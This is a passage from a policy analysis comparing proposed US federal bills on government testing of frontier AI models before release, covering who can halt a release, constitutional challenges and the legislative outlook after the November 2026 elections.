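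| | Hawley-Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Energy Department | Evaluators licensed by Commerce | Evaluators registered with Commerce |
| Timing | Before release, no set period | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months | Periodic |
| Who can stop a release after a bad result | Nobody | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge |
| State law | No provision | Bars new duties on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overrides some laws |
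| Status | In a Senate committee | In two House committees | Not introduced |

Other bills are narrower. A House bill of June 25 would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). The Congressional Research Service notes that the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, would require evaluations before deployment, but the bill mainly addresses discrimination.

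### Who should be able to stop a release

The leak of Anthropic's draft set off an argument among supporters of federal rules. Safety advocates told Stanciuc's publication, The Next Web, that they were "viscerally angry". Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

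The advocates' best argument is that an official who has to assemble evidence of imminent catastrophe, file a case and wait for a judge may act too late. A developer can't recall published weights, and criminals can use a closed model within hours of its release. Anthropic's draft makes this problem worse by giving evaluators 72 hours to report and not tying their work to the launch date. If they finished on a Friday and the company released the model on Monday, Commerce might hear of the danger on launch day.

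Advocates also want licenses because a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator will tend to avoid a strict one. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to revoke an evaluator's license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the evaluator had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it. This would give evaluators a strong reason to look hard for problems, but also a reason to flag every possible one. Only a few organizations may qualify for a license, since applicants would have to prove that they are independent of the AI industry.

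Anthropic can cite its own experience to argue for involving a judge, because a court would have asked to see Commerce's evidence before the June shutdown. The FRONTIER Act would improve on that episode by requiring the Secretary to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and send a copy to Congress within three days. But except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, and the entire 18-day shutdown would have fit within that period.

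Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded that the draft put the company's published ideas into bill language for a few offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted Congress to pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded, because people read a draft bill as a statement of what its author is asking for. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's tactics, but it doesn't answer the company's point about courts, whose merit doesn't depend on who makes it.

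### Whether a mandate would slow or entrench developers

Opponents of any mandate worry that it would help China. If every American release had to wait 30 days for a test, the eight-month lead that the government's CAISI measured over DeepSeek V4 Pro would shrink to about seven months. It would shrink only once, because developers could work on the next model while testers examined the current one. A month matters to a company competing for customers, but it would matter less if the rule applied to all its American rivals. The objection is much stronger against an open-ended review, such as the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because a developer couldn't plan around it.

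Mandates could also protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI could easily afford a team of lawyers and safety staff that costs $20 million a year, but the same expense could put a startup out of business. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to avoid this with their size tiers. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

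But a laboratory that had spent $12 billion of its investors' money and earned $1 billion over three years would not count as very large under these tiers, so it would not need a licensed evaluator. A company that has just trained its first frontier model and hasn't started selling it may be in this position. A better rule would drop the revenue test and rely on spending, since a company that can spend $10 billion on development can afford an evaluator.

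Some safety groups think the compromise bills demand too little. One said the June discussion draft didn't do enough about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported that draft as a first step, said in July that comments from researchers and civil society had produced a better bill.

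### Compelled speech and delayed releases

A developer could argue that even a clear testing mandate from Congress is unconstitutional. No court has ruled on compulsory testing of an AI model, so lawyers must reason by analogy from cases about military recruiters, films, hotels and pesticides.

The compelled-speech objection to state disclosure laws applies to federal ones too. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve a lot of judgment. Congress could reduce the legal risk by requiring them to give these assessments to the government in confidence and publish only facts, such as which tests they ran and for how long.

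Letting someone test a model is further from speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that cut federal funds to universities whose law schools gave military recruiters less access than other employers. The Court reasoned that the law regulated what the schools did, not what they said. Requiring a developer to give testers access to its model also regulates conduct, and nobody would mistake a tester's findings for the developer's own views.

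An order to build a version of a model without safeguards is harder to defend. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that writing code is speech and that the government was compelling it to speak. The FBI found another way in and dropped the case before an appeals court could decide. Congress could avoid the question of compelled speech by requiring companies to provide only versions they already have, and by letting testers modify the model themselves on the company's servers.

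The greatest First Amendment risk comes from delaying or blocking a release, because some appeals courts have treated computer code as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to block a film must go to court promptly, prove the case there and get a quick decision. Anthropic's draft would fit that rule well, but the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would not.

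The government would reply that it was restricting what a model can do, regardless of any message it conveys. The Court held in 2002 that permit systems unrelated to content, such as those for events in a park, don't need all of *Freedman*'s protections. The government's argument is probably good for a model that breaks into computers, but weaker for one that explains how to make a pathogen.

Congress could satisfy both sides of the policy debate and most judges by letting the Secretary stop a release for ten days without a judge's approval, but requiring that approval to extend the stop. Officials could still act within hours, and no company would have its product held back for six weeks without a court hearing.

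### Inspection without a warrant

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, under the Fourth Amendment, an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand. A hotel owner who refused could be arrested on the spot, with no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The Court also declined to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry, so it is unlikely to put AI developers in that category.

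The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a similar flaw, because its fines start as soon as a developer refuses a demand. A developer that spent 30 days arguing that the Energy Department didn't need its training data, and then lost, would owe at least $30 million. The Supreme Court has held since 1908 that penalties so heavy that nobody dares to challenge a law can violate the Constitution. The statute should let a developer ask a judge to review a demand within a few days, and fines should begin only after the judge has ruled.

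Testing by private evaluators would still raise a Fourth Amendment problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that drug tests by private railroads counted as government searches when federal rules required them. It then allowed the tests without a warrant, because the need for safety was strong and the rules left little room for arbitrary choices. That reasoning would help a testing statute that specified which models it covered, when the tests took place and what testers could examine. A law that let officials pick any company at any time would be much easier to challenge.

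### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides for sale. It objected when the agency planned to use the data to evaluate competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public.

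The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data or using them for competitors could be a taking. After 1978, the statute specified how the agency could use and disclose companies' data. The Court found no taking of data submitted on those terms, because Monsanto had known the conditions and accepted them in order to sell pesticides.

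A testing law could work the same way. Congress would state what testers may see and what they may do with it, and a developer that wanted to release a frontier model would accept those terms. However, the Court limited this reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins. It held that selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit that the government can grant in return for property. The government would want to show that a model with strong hacking ability is more like a dangerous pesticide than a raisin. This would be easiest if the law covered only models with dangerous abilities.

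Confidential testing does much less damage to a trade secret than publication, because a secret keeps its value as long as competitors don't learn it. The FRONTIER Act lets developers remove trade secrets from public reports and set reasonable security rules for evaluators, and it exempts assessments from public records requests. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no comparable clauses. Existing law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, but a bill that lets officials collect model weights should add its own limits on copying, storage and use.

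A successful takings claim would usually cost the government money without stopping the tests. The Court refused to block the pesticide program because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterward. Compensation for a leaked frontier model could run to billions of dollars, which is a good practical reason to leave the weights on the developer's servers.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the ones they still want. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. In September, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become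 more willing to regulate AI, but he warned that the process might be slow.

The new majority will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Given the licensing disclaimer in his June order, Trump would have to reverse himself to sign a bill that made a model's release depend on a government test.

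The president wants a law that overrides state AI rules, which only Congress can give him. The FRONTIER Act offers that in exchange for federal duties on developers, and this trade is the most plausible way to get his signature. But House Democrats, who objected to the June draft when they were in the minority, will probably demand more in return now that they no longer are. California, New York and Illinois, whose laws are most at stake, all send large Democratic delegations to the House. Those members are unlikely to give up Illinois's audits for weaker federal ones.

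Trump would also have to accept a limit on his own power, because the FRONTIER Act would replace letters like the one to Anthropic with written findings, deadlines and eventual review in court. An administration that thinks the letter worked may see little reason to sign the bill. A court ruling against the use of export controls on a chatbot would give it more reason to sign, because the President would then need Congress to restore that power.

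For these reasons, a law on reporting and audits looks more likely in 2027 than one that requires a government test before release. Sponsors could give a testing requirement a better chance by attaching it to the annual defense bill, which presidents rarely veto, and by limiting it to notice of a new model, 30 days of access on the developer's servers, and a judge's approval for any longer delay.
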